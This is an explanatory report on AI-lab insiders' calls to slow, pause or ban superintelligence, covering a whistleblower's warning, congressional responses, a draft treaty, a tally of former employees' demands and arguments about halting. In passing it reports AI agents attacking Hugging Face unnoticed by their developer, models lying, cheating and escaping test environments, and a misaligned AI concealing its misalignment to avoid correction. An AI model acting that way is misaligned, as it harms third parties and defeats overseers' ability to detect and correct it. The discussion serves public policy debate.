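Morgan Dwyer, who runs policy development at OpenAI, told Menin that it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Dwyer added that nobody should train a model without "an extremely strong case" that people can keep it under control. Read literally, that is a conditional pause, and a stricter one than anything Coxon had proposed, since it would apply to each company whatever its rivals did. Its effect would depend on who decides whether the case is strong enough. The council's proposals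 would require a third party to validate some AI systems before anyone could deploy them in the city, but companies would still decide for themselves whether to train a model.

The council was also considering bills to let people harmed by AI sue its developers in some circumstances, and to give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay. Such a reward could partly make up for lost equity, but it would not help someone like Coxon, who reported no violation that the city could punish with a fine.

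### Why this warning spread

Lichtenberg compared the view counts. Jan Leike's resignation posts about OpenAI drew 6.1 million views in 2024, and Sharma's letter drew about a million in its first 48 hours. Coxon's post drew over 150 million within two days, roughly 25 times as many as Leike's. One person can account for several views.

Leike's message differed from Coxon's more than Lichtenberg's description, "nearly identical," suggests. Leike complained that one company, OpenAI, had put products ahead of safety, and a reader who did not care about OpenAI could ignore him. Coxon wrote that the people building AI think it could kill everyone within a few years. But Hinton had said something similar in 2023, when he was already one of the most famous scientists in the field, so the content of the warning cannot be the whole explanation.

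When Hinton left Google, data centres were not a political issue. By September 2026, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey did not think it was good to build them rapidly, and 77% worried about higher electricity bills. Many people who had never thought about superintelligence were already angry with the industry. This shift in public opinion only partly explains Sharma's smaller audience, because pollsters date it to February and March, just when he resigned. His letter was also much harder to summarise.

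The Hugging Face attack in July probably mattered more. Forlini and her editor thought it gave the public a concrete example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Coxon could refer to an event his readers had heard of, while Hinton and Leike had described a possibility. Hubinger's reply made it hard to dismiss Coxon as one disgruntled employee. Coxon gave interviews to major news organisations the same day, and the singer Sheryl Crow told her Instagram followers to take him seriously.

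Lichtenberg also offers a less flattering explanation. In what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, people find a claim more plausible each time they hear it repeated, so they repeat it themselves, whatever the evidence. Which post starts a cascade can depend on chance, such as who happened to share it first. Cascades can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to believe him more or less than Sharma or Hinton.

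Coxon was surprised by the response. He told ABC that he had not been hoping for a big one and thought the moment had been "ripe for this sort of chat". He had noticed the change inside the companies too, where people had recently started talking about the big risks a couple of times a week.

### How Congress reacted

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, also a Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, judged that lawmakers still had only "concepts of a plan".

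Lawmakers' proposals varied widely. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his existing bipartisan bill to make developers build a "kill switch" into every AI system so that a human could shut it down. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, which went well beyond what Coxon had asked for. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wanted "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" because the country needs AI to flourish. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee, an idea Lieu had already raised privately with House Democratic leaders.

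A kill switch would be useful against a model that misbehaves where people can see it, but less so in a case like the one in July, when OpenAI did not know for days what its agents were doing.

The Republican leaders of the House did not treat the matter as urgent. The House had only four days in session left before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres. Complaints about data centres had probably helped Coxon find an audience, but the bill did not address his own complaint. Many Democrats talked about taking up AI in 2027 if they won a majority.

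Not every lawmaker was convinced. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who bring extreme predictions to Congress usually damage their own credibility. The lawmaker still supported a select committee on AI, because then their own staff would not have to learn the subject.

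## Insiders who support a prohibition, and a count of what the others asked for

Jacob Coxon did not ask for a lasting ban on superintelligence, but a few insiders already had. Geoffrey Hinton, Daniel Kokotajlo and 15 people then working at frontier labs signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025.

### One sentence with two conditions

The prohibition would end only once there was both broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The statement does not specify how either condition would be judged, such as who would declare a consensus or what share of the public would count as strong support. It has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

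Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's launch release set a lower threshold, AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. A lab would presumably reach that threshold sooner, so a law based on the release would apply earlier than one based on the preamble.

The institute also polled 2,000 American adults. According to SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025), 64% wanted work on superhuman AI either suspended until someone proves it safe or banned outright. Only 5% supported the current, unregulated development of advanced AI. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, cited this to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That goes too far, because the 95% include people who have no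 opinion and people who would accept a race with some rules. The 64% figure is better evidence that superhuman AI lacks strong public support, although the institute campaigns for the ban.

### Whether it is a ban

Tegmark said in the same Future of Life Institute release that experts "want to ban" superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said there that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers think might cause human extinction.

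Russell's description fits the scientific condition well. Regulators make drug companies show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, and nobody calls that a ban on medicine. The description fits the condition about public support less well, because a drug company doesn't have to win over the public before it starts a trial. Nobody can currently show that superintelligence would be safe, so the law would work as a ban from its first day.

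Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, gave a different reason for not calling it a pause in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He read the text as forbidding only actions with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence, so labs could go on building ordinary AI. He pointed out that the loudest critics thought superintelligence was more than a few years away, so by their own forecasts the ban would barely affect anyone for years. This was a fair answer to those critics in 2025, but it would not reassure a lab that expects to automate its own research soon.

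Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined OpenAI, made the most serious objection. He thought that enforcing such a ban would take a global organisation with enormous power, which might be worse than the danger. He said he would have stayed silent if the statement had simply said "never". The clause about proving safety first worried him, because he could not see how the research needed for that proof could continue under the ban.

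Kokotajlo was surprised, because he had assumed the organisers put the clause in as a concession to people like Ball. Tegmark replied that campaigners rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are much easier to implement. He was right about that, so supporters of a prohibition eventually have to explain how they would enforce one.

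### Which insiders signed

Hinton left Google in May 2023, ten years after selling it his company, DNNresearch. As Paul reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, he wanted to discuss the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", and he added that Google had "acted very responsibly". Unlike most people who later left OpenAI with a warning, he did not criticize his employer.

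At first he opposed a pause. He did not sign the pause letter of March 2023, and Fortune (2023) quoted him calling a pause "utterly unrealistic". He said China would carry on if the United States stopped, and that developers should continue but put comparable resources into making AI safe. Yet a week earlier, according to another Fortune article (2023), he had said that companies should not scale the technology up further "until they have understood whether they can control it". The two remarks are compatible if he thought stopping would be right but nobody would do it.

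Hinton's 2023 remark about control is very close to the first condition in the statement he signed two and a half years later. He may have become more willing to ask for something unlikely. He may also have found the 2025 demand easier to support because it covers only superintelligence, while the pause letter covered every model more powerful than GPT-4. Fortune reported that he puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity after superintelligence is developed at 10% to 20%.

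Kokotajlo called the statement "basically common sense" and said it needed much more work to become a detailed policy. He recalled people at OpenAI saying that the company had to sell the public on AGI, or the public would be angry and not let them build it. If he remembers this correctly, some of his colleagues saw public support as something to win through marketing, which helps explain why he would want it to be a legal condition. He signed the statement nine months before he and his coauthors published Plan A.

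In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted the current lab employees who had signed. Here they are next to the first-day signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", the 2026 request for tools to slow down:

| Employer | Prohibition, by November 2025 | Tools for pacing, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 533 |
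| OpenAI | 4 | 330 |
| Google DeepMind (for 2026, all of Google) | 5 | 191 |
| Meta | 0 | 62 |

None of the 15 were in their company's leadership. The institute counted only one chief executive of an AI developer, Peng Zhang of the Chinese company z.AI. The institute's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, also mentioned researchers from Meta, who may have been former employees.

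About 75 times as many people signed the milder 2026 statement as the 2025 one, but this ratio exaggerates the difference in what lab employees believe. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the 2026 statement, its organisers aimed it at lab staff and let them sign anonymously, and it appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. None of these conditions applied when 15 people signed the 2025 statement.

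Other employees support stronger measures than they have signed. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau urged lab employees who would prefer a ban on AGI to say so openly. Several lab employees replied under the post, and their views differed widely. One, who works on making Anthropic's models more capable, thought a worldwide moratorium on all progress in AI capabilities for a few decades, which is very nearly a full halt, would be substantially better than the present course. But the same person would probably have preferred to slow development by a factor of five to ten and keep the option of a pause. An OpenAI employee opposed any pause or ban on AI in general but would happily support banning dangerous superintelligence in advance.

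Some former AI lab employees joined a march for a conditional pause in March 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026), which did not name them.

### The case for stopping first

Jeffrey Ladish, another signatory, wrote that building superintelligence under intense competition, with anything like today's understanding, "would be insane". The fullest version of this argument comes from outside the labs, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Nate Soares works. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty and explained why they thought milder measures would fail:

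1. Developers cannot write a goal into a model, and nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice. Current models sometimes lie and cheat even though their developers try to prevent it.
2. A mistake with a superintelligent system could be permanent, so people might not get a second attempt.
3. Nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. A lab that waits for a clear sign of danger may already have trained the dangerous model.
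4. Stopping gets harder with time. More chips spread around the world, and once a dangerous model exists, governments have to police its use as well as the training of new ones.
5. Even a 10% chance of extinction is far more than society accepts elsewhere. Regulators impose strict rules on the nuclear industry for accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

The third step separates this position most clearly from Dario Amodei's. He thinks researchers needed models that deceive and cheat before they could learn much from a pause. Scher and colleagues want to stop before such models become dangerous, because they don't trust anyone to notice in time.

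The 10% figure is less widely accepted than they suggest. In the 2023 survey they cite, only 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. But the comparison with nuclear safety would still hold at 1%. A stronger objection would be that a halt would not work, or that its drawbacks would be too great.

### What the draft treaty would forbid

The United States and China would lead a coalition and recruit as many other countries as possible. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A deal between only those two countries might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

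The treaty would limit training by the total number of computing operations used:

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 operations | Illegal |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10^22 operations | Free |

The treaty's limit on training compute is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Of the models already public in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computing to train as the treaty would allow, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much. People could keep using existing models, but no lab could train a new one on that scale.

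Although it is called a prohibition, the treaty is therefore very close to a full halt in practice. It differs mainly in setting out how the restrictions might end. The conditions could include a research field that has solved alignment problems for years, agreement that its methods work, and strong controls on misuse. Scher and colleagues think meeting them might take decades.

To enforce the ceiling, governments would find existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half that speed, 16 chips would need about four years to reach 10^24 operations but only two weeks to reach 10^22. A small hidden cluster could therefore train a model without the required approval, but would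 struggle to complete a run that was banned outright.

The limit on training would soon stop being effective without a limit on research. Better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a lab could do with 10^24 operations what takes 10^26 today. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was a single discovery worth about two years of normal progress. The treaty would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable but allow work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

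Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. They think governments could check compliance because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would interview researchers, encourage whistleblowers and make sure medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. A country that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and eventually other action to disrupt its project.

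They list other drawbacks too. The world would go without useful AI, industry and financial markets would lose money, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might leak secrets. Governments could also abuse the power to monitor researchers and computers. They answer that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. This is a good answer for people who expect superintelligence soon, but it is much less persuasive to those who don't, because they see new government powers introduced to prevent something that may not happen.

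In late 2025, Scher and colleagues believed their draft treaty would work technically if governments adopted it then. They also warned that controlling training would not be enough if an AI could do much of the work of AI research, because people could use that AI to find more efficient algorithms. The draft does not cover this case. AI already writes most of the code at the leading labs, so governments might now also need to control how people use existing models, which they say would be more invasive.

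Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen commented on an earlier version of the treaty. Their own Plan A differs from it on a central point, because it would let labs carefully build AIs at the level of human experts and use them for alignment research. Scher and colleagues call reliance on automated alignment research "an irresponsible gamble", because early AIs may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust. Whether to stop now or later depends largely on whether AIs can be relied on for this research.

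### A permanent ban in Congress

On 3 September 2026, five days before Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that goes further than the 2025 statement. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. They had not yet released the full text, but a summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists the main measures:

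- a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence;
- a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has set rules and a process for reviewing models;
- a cabinet-level agency to monitor frontier systems, have dangerous capabilities removed and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence;
- up to 20 years in prison for people who break the law, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies;
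- an American policy of seeking similar bans around the world.

The pause would end once the regulator was ready, which might take a few years. The ban would last until Congress passed another law to allow superintelligence, even if scientists and the public both came to support it.

The bill also defines superintelligence much more broadly than the statement. The bill would cover a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The statement covers only AI that clearly beats every human at nearly everything. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, which its president, Greg Brockman, said might be powerful enough to count as AGI. Read literally, the bill could permanently ban products already on sale. The sponsors probably did not intend this, since their press release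 describes systems that "surpass human intelligence".

Sanders and Casar used the labs' own promises to argue for their bill. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quoted Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as having committed to stop or pause if their technology outgrew their safeguards. According to the senator's office, an earlier Sanders bill quoted Amodei as being "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Unlike Amodei's offer, the pause in the new bill would not depend on other countries.

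### Counting 21 former employees

The table below covers named former employees of frontier labs who, since 2023, have publicly warned about severe risks from advanced AI or about how their lab was handling those risks. It gives the strongest demand each person has ever made, including after joining another lab, in steps from free speech (1) to a full halt (6). The date is when the person resigned or first warned publicly.

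| Person | Former employer | Date | Highest demand | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google | May 2023 | Prohibition on superintelligence | 5 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | April 2024 | Prohibition on superintelligence | 5 |
| Jacob Coxon | OpenAI, Anthropic | September 2026 | Slowdown, perhaps a temporary ban | 4 |
| Bilal Chughtai | Google DeepMind | September 2026 | Slowdown | 4 |
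| William Saunders | OpenAI | June 2024 | Tools for pacing | 3 |
| Daniel Ziegler | OpenAI | June 2024 | Tools for pacing | 3 |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | Tools for pacing | 3 |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI | July 2026 | Tools for pacing | 3 |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI | October 2024 | Stronger public oversight, international cooperation | 2, unclear |
| Steven Adler | OpenAI | January 2025 | Regulation to end the race | 2, unclear |
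| Joe Benton | Anthropic | September 2026 | Transparency and independent safeguards | 2 |
| Jacob Hilton | OpenAI | June 2024 | Right to warn | 1 |
| Carroll Wainwright | OpenAI | June 2024 | Right to warn | 1 |
| Ramana Kumar | Google DeepMind | June 2024 | Right to warn | 1 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | OpenAI | Spring 2024 | Better security, an independent board | Off the scale |
| Gretchen Krueger | OpenAI | May 2024 | Shared Leike's concerns | Unclear |
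| Richard Ngo | OpenAI | November 2024 | No policy demand | Unclear |
| Rosie Campbell | OpenAI | Late 2024 | No policy demand | Unclear |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | No policy demand | Unclear |
| Alex Turner | Google DeepMind | October 2026 | Limits on military use | Unclear |
| David Robinson | OpenAI | October 2026 | No policy demand reported | Unclear |

Benton backed Coxon's account of Anthropic. *Second Anthropic insider raises alarm over AI race to superintelligence* (The New Indian Express, 2026) calls him a former member of the company's safety team, and he says he used to manage its Scalable Oversight team.

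The count leaves out people who objected to something else, such as Zoë Hitzig on advertising and Suchir Balaji on copyright. It also omits Ryan Beiermeister, the safety executive who, according to CNN (2026), opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT before OpenAI fired her. Fortune reported that former OpenAI employees wanted state officials to keep the company under its nonprofit's control. The count does not include them on that basis alone, because the demand was about who runs OpenAI, not how fast it develops AI.

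None of the 21 insiders called for a full halt. Two, Hinton and Kokotajlo (about 10%), supported a prohibition. Two more asked for a slowdown or a conditional pause, which brings the total to four, or 19%.

"Few" therefore overstates support for a full halt and is about right for a prohibition. It would be misleading for restrictions in general, because 11 of the 21 asked for at least oversight or the means to slow down. Excluding the seven people without a clear place on the scale matters less, since Hinton and Kokotajlo would then be two of 14, or 14%.

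### How much the unclear cases matter

Some of the placements could easily be one or two steps too low. Adler may have wanted a slowdown. While working at OpenAI, Ngo wrote in an online discussion that he would like AI development "to go more slowly", which is not quite a demand. Counting both at step 4 would raise the number who wanted at least a slowdown from four to six. Brundage might belong at step 3, since he wanted research into ways for labs to verify one another's safety. Some of those at step 1 may have been among the roughly 120 employees who backed California's SB 1047, which would move them to step 2.

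None of these changes would affect the number who supported a prohibition. The seven people without a clear place on the scale could change it, because nobody knows what most of them would support. If all seven privately favoured a prohibition, the total would be nine of 21, too many to call "few". There is no evidence that they do, and Aschenbrenner almost certainly doesn't, since Scher and colleagues cite him as a proponent of racing ahead while slowing opponents.

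Both placements at step 5 depend on signatures, which take much less commitment than a campaign. Hinton has warned about AI for years, but his name on a one-sentence statement does not show that he would accept a treaty like MIRI's. Kokotajlo has done more, because Plan A includes a long pause before superintelligence. But his Senate testimony of September 2026 alone would put him at step 4, leaving only Hinton at step 5. Several placements at step 3 also depend on signatures, on a statement that the signers' own employer had endorsed.

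Press coverage also shaped the list. Fifteen of the 21 had worked at OpenAI, whose leadership crisis and exit agreements made its departures news, and none had left Meta or xAI. This bias probably makes the finding that nobody asked for a full halt more reliable than the other counts. A former lab employee who demanded an immediate end to frontier development would make headlines, so reporters are less likely to have missed one than someone who wanted better audits.

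The table omits people who left without explaining why. It includes only some of the AGI safety staff whose departures from OpenAI Kokotajlo described to Goldman in August 2024. The others' silence in 2024 is weak evidence of what they would support now. Sutskever praised OpenAI when he left in May 2024. He is in the table only because he signed "Pacing the Frontier" two years later, a signature Notebookcheck reported.

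## The reasons insiders give for not asking for a full halt

None of the 21 former employees in the count asked for a full halt, and most current employees who have spoken up have asked for no more than the means to slow down. In November 2026, Dario Amodei gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and people can build it safely. Other insiders add that a pause could make things worse if it broke down, that safety researchers need better models than they have, or that nobody knows yet whether stopping will be necessary. Some of these arguments apply to any halt, but others apply only to stopping alone or too soon, and a person who holds only those could still support a halt that every country joined.

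### Stopping alone

Competition is the reason with the most signatures behind it. The July 2026 statement named it as the obstacle to slowing down alone. Amodei argues that a careful lab that gave up would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. If Anthropic stays in, he says, it can show that careful development pays and push its rivals to compete on safety.

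An example with illustrative numbers shows how two labs can both want a halt and still keep racing. Suppose each lab values building superintelligence first without a catastrophe at 100, its rival doing so at 30, and a catastrophe at 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, and the chance of catastrophe is 40%. If only one races, it can take more care, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 20%. If both stop, there is no catastrophe but the benefits come late, so each lab values that outcome at 70.

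If both labs race, each therefore gets 39, which is 60% of 65, the average of 100 and 30. If only one races, it gets 80% of 100, or 80, and the lab that stopped gets 80% of 30, or 24.

| | Lab B stops | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A stops | A gets 70, B gets 70 | A gets 24, B gets 80 |
| Lab A races | A gets 80, B gets 24 | A gets 39, B gets 39 |

A does better by racing whether B stops (80 against 70) or races (39 against 24). The same is true for B, so both race and end up with 39, although both would prefer the 70 they would get if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A would do better by stopping alone only if its joining the race made the race far more dangerous. With these values, the chance of catastrophe when both race would have to be above 63%.

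Now suppose an agreement with inspections takes 20 points from any lab that races. Racing then brings 60 points if the other lab stops and 19 if it doesn't, so stopping is better in both cases. If inspectors catch only half the cheats, the penalty has to be 40 points.

So the table supports a binding agreement. It does not by itself count against a halt, because "stop" could equally mean a slowdown, a ten-year pause or a permanent ban. A lab that slows down alone also loses ground, though less than one that halts. Anyone who uses this argument to favor a joint slowdown over a joint halt needs another reason, such as that governments would agree to a slowdown more readily.

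The result also depends on how dangerous each lab thinks its own AI is. Daniel Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a country's nuclear weapons are extremely unlikely to go off by accident and hurt it. He thinks AIs built under current conditions would more likely than not turn on people, which would raise the 20% in the table. Once the risk of racing alone passes 30%, a lab that cheats on a joint stop gets less than the 70 it would get by keeping its word. Each lab would then stop if it were confident that the other would, and inspections would mainly provide reassurance.

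Some people favor stopping first even though they accept that rivals would carry on. The essay *We're Not Ready* considers a US moratorium on training runs larger than those behind the best current models. It concludes that a moratorium with broad public support would probably be good, even without signs of progress on enforcing it abroad. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, went further. He wrote that the best course is to "pause AI R&D as soon as possible", to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then to negotiate. The United States would resume only if talks failed and China seemed set on racing, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

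A pause that can be reversed answers part of the objection, because it doesn't concede the race to anyone. But it would have to produce results quickly. Scher and colleagues expect a Chinese company to catch up in about six months, and arms control talks usually take longer than that.

### A pause that breaks down

Kokotajlo's main worry about a pause is that it could end badly. He told 80,000 Hours that the speed of AI progress depends heavily on computing power, which would keep growing under an agreement to pause. Companies barred from training new models would still buy chips to run the old ones. If the agreement collapsed after some years, the labs would go back to racing with far more chips than they had when they stopped.

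Suppose the stock of chips triples every year. It would be 9 times as large after two years and 81 times as large after four. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives a way to turn this into time. By the AI Futures Project's estimate, ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion, the rapid run from automated AI research to superintelligence, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have lasted a year without any pause would then shrink like this:

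| Length of the pause | Computing power when it breaks down | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 1x | 1 year |
| 2 years | 9x | about 11 weeks |
| 4 years | 81x | about 17 days |

Governments would have a couple of weeks to notice a problem, when they might otherwise have had months. They would also be more tempted to cheat, since a project that secretly started first could finish before anyone reacted.

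Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought essay, compares Plan A, Kokotajlo's proposed slowdown, to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with wooden structures to study it from. He is not criticizing a shutdown. Plan A holds back new algorithms but lets computing power grow about 100-fold by 2033 and roughly another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal failed in 2033, an intelligence explosion that would otherwise take a year would take two weeks, and in 2040 it might take a day. Companies would also have published algorithms that regulators had forbidden them to use, and a cheat could adopt them all at once.

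The argument therefore weighs against pausing AI training while factories keep making chips. It mostly doesn't apply to a halt that also limits chips, which is one of the two remedies people have proposed. Davidson leans towards banning new chip factories and data centres at first and letting models improve slowly through better software. He admits that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that large models whose reasoning people can read are probably safer than small, efficient ones whose reasoning they can't. But governments could add chips later if this went badly, whereas hardly anyone would agree to tear down existing data centres.

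Scher and colleagues considered the more drastic step of having governments decommission existing chips and chip factories. A country that broke the treaty might then need ten years or more to rebuild. They decided against it so that people could keep using today's AI, and accepted that a country that openly broke the treaty might be able to move fast.

Plan A itself proposes the other remedy. If the deal fails, each side destroys the data centres the other has built since the deal began, or shuts them down with a kill switch. Davidson doubts that inspectors would detect cheating fast enough or that anyone could destroy the buildings in time, but he worries most about whether a government would choose to do it. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side attacks when it knows the other would hit back. The same reasoning would lead each side to leave the other's data centres alone, which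 is the opposite of what Plan A needs. The losses would also be enormous, because stopping a cheat from rebuilding would mean destroying the cheat's chip factories and robots as well, and by then these could make up most of the physical economy.

*Plan A by AI 2040* questions whether speed is the main danger and suggests that the risk depends more on how much people know about aligning AI. If so, four well-used years might be worth having even if a faster race followed. Davidson says the answer depends on how likely extinction was to begin with. A faster explosion hardly matters if extinction was 99% likely, but if it was 10% likely and a shortage of chips would have prevented any explosion, a broken pause could make matters much worse. The argument should therefore trouble someone with Evan Hubinger's estimate, a little over 10%, more than it troubles Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has called for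 an indefinite worldwide moratorium.

### Safety research on better models

Amodei and Kokotajlo both think alignment research needs capable models. Amodei wants to study them, which is why he thinks a pause in 2023 would have come too early. Kokotajlo wants them to do the research, so his plan, Plan A, does not halt development immediately. When the commentator Maxwell Tabarrok dismissed Plan A as another call to pause and think, Thomas Larsen, its lead author, replied that it recommends scaling quickly to AIs as capable as top human experts and pausing only then. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reproduces the exchange.

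The case for studying better models has weakened since 2023. Models now cheat, lie and break out of test environments, so researchers already have a lot to study, and a halt need not stop them from studying these models. Someone who agreed with Amodei about 2023 could consistently support a halt today. Amodei would probably answer that the next generation will misbehave in new ways that researchers can't learn about from current models. That is true, but the same argument will apply to every generation, including the one that is too dangerous to build.

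Kokotajlo's case is harder to answer, because today's models are not expert alignment researchers. OpenAI's superalignment team wanted to automate alignment research, and Anthropic's alignment scientists still have this as a central aim. Scher and colleagues grant that it might work if developers were far more cautious than they are now, but add that the companies have not published detailed plans for it. Either the first human-level AIs would already have to be aligned and trying to help, or people would have to get honest work out of AIs that were not aligned. Scher and colleagues think that neither is likely and that it would be hard to know whether either was true.

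In comments that Mowshowitz collected, Nate Soares of MIRI predicted that people and AIs working together on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks an honest AI would tell people to stop trying to build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, but that they would be unlikely to listen.

Kokotajlo concedes much of this. He told 80,000 Hours that a clever AI that realised it was misaligned might hide this until it no longer had to, so people would discover the failure too late. Plan A keeps its expert-level AIs in guarded data centres for that reason. But guards can only stop an AI from escaping, and people would still have to judge whether its research was right. If checking a solution is much easier than finding one, as it often is in mathematics, Kokotajlo's approach is promising. In the best case in Astral Codex Ten's account of the plan, for example, the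 AIs design a more mathematical kind of successor that people can prove things about. But if a wrong answer can look as convincing as a right one, Soares has the stronger argument.

### What a delay would cost

Amodei, who started out as a biologist, has a personal connection to this argument. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. On this view, every death from one of those diseases during a halt is a reason against halting.

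A rough calculation shows how much this should count. About 60 million people die every year, out of a little over 8 billion. Suppose advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths. Each year of delay would then lead to 30 million more deaths, just under 0.4% of everyone alive. If a halt lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points for each year it lasted, it would on average save more lives than were lost to the delay, even ignoring future generations. The break-even reduction in risk is less than one percentage point for a two-year pause and about 11 for a thirty-year halt.

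By this measure, AI's benefits are a weak argument against a short pause for anyone who takes the risk of extinction seriously. They are a much stronger argument against a halt lasting decades, which someone who puts the total risk at 5% could reasonably reject on these grounds alone. The figures for longer lives rest on the favorable assumption that AI's cures would come as soon as Amodei hopes and reach everyone.

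Amodei does not treat the benefits as decisive either. In the interview *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, the host suggested that slowing progress too much might be the bigger danger. Amodei said he understood those stakes, but some risks threatened civilisation and he did not want to take "idle chances" with them. He then rejected a pause mainly because he thought it was impossible.

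A halt would preserve some of AI's benefits. 80,000 Hours reports Kokotajlo's view that even if AI never improved again, spreading today's models through the economy would, over 20 years, change the world about as much as the internet did. The draft treaty would leave those models in use, though it would probably delay cures that need more capable ones. Kokotajlo wants the abundance too. "We're not exactly de-growthers," he told Semafor, and added that people have to avoid the risks to benefit from the growth.

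Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, argues that besides the lost cures, waiting leaves the world exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that a trustworthy AI might help prevent. As people spend longer on alignment, the remaining risk from AI shrinks while these other risks add up. At some point, waiting longer does more harm than good. He thinks that point is decades rather than centuries away.

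In his November essay, Amodei also objected to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on how people build and govern it. This is a fair criticism of the calculation above, which treats the risk as a single number. But how fast to build is one of the choices that affect the risk, so his objection gives no reason to rule out stopping. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

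### Building the brake before using it

Many of the employees who signed the July statement did not claim to know that a slowdown would be necessary. Their reasoning is easy to defend. A halt would be a very expensive mistake if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology, while the tools for one would cost much less and be useful either way. So governments should build the tools now and wait for evidence before using them. Amodei's June 2026 proposals followed the same pattern. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted immediate compulsory testing for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, with more aggressive regulation later if AI became more of a threat.

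"Wait for evidence" is vague. To make it more precise, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and has never been a lab insider, proposed that optimists and pessimists agree in advance on a set of triggers, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25%. If enough of them occurred, both sides would take a pause much more seriously. Buterin doesn't know whether superintelligence is close, but he thinks optimists could accept the agreement because they expect the triggers never to be met.

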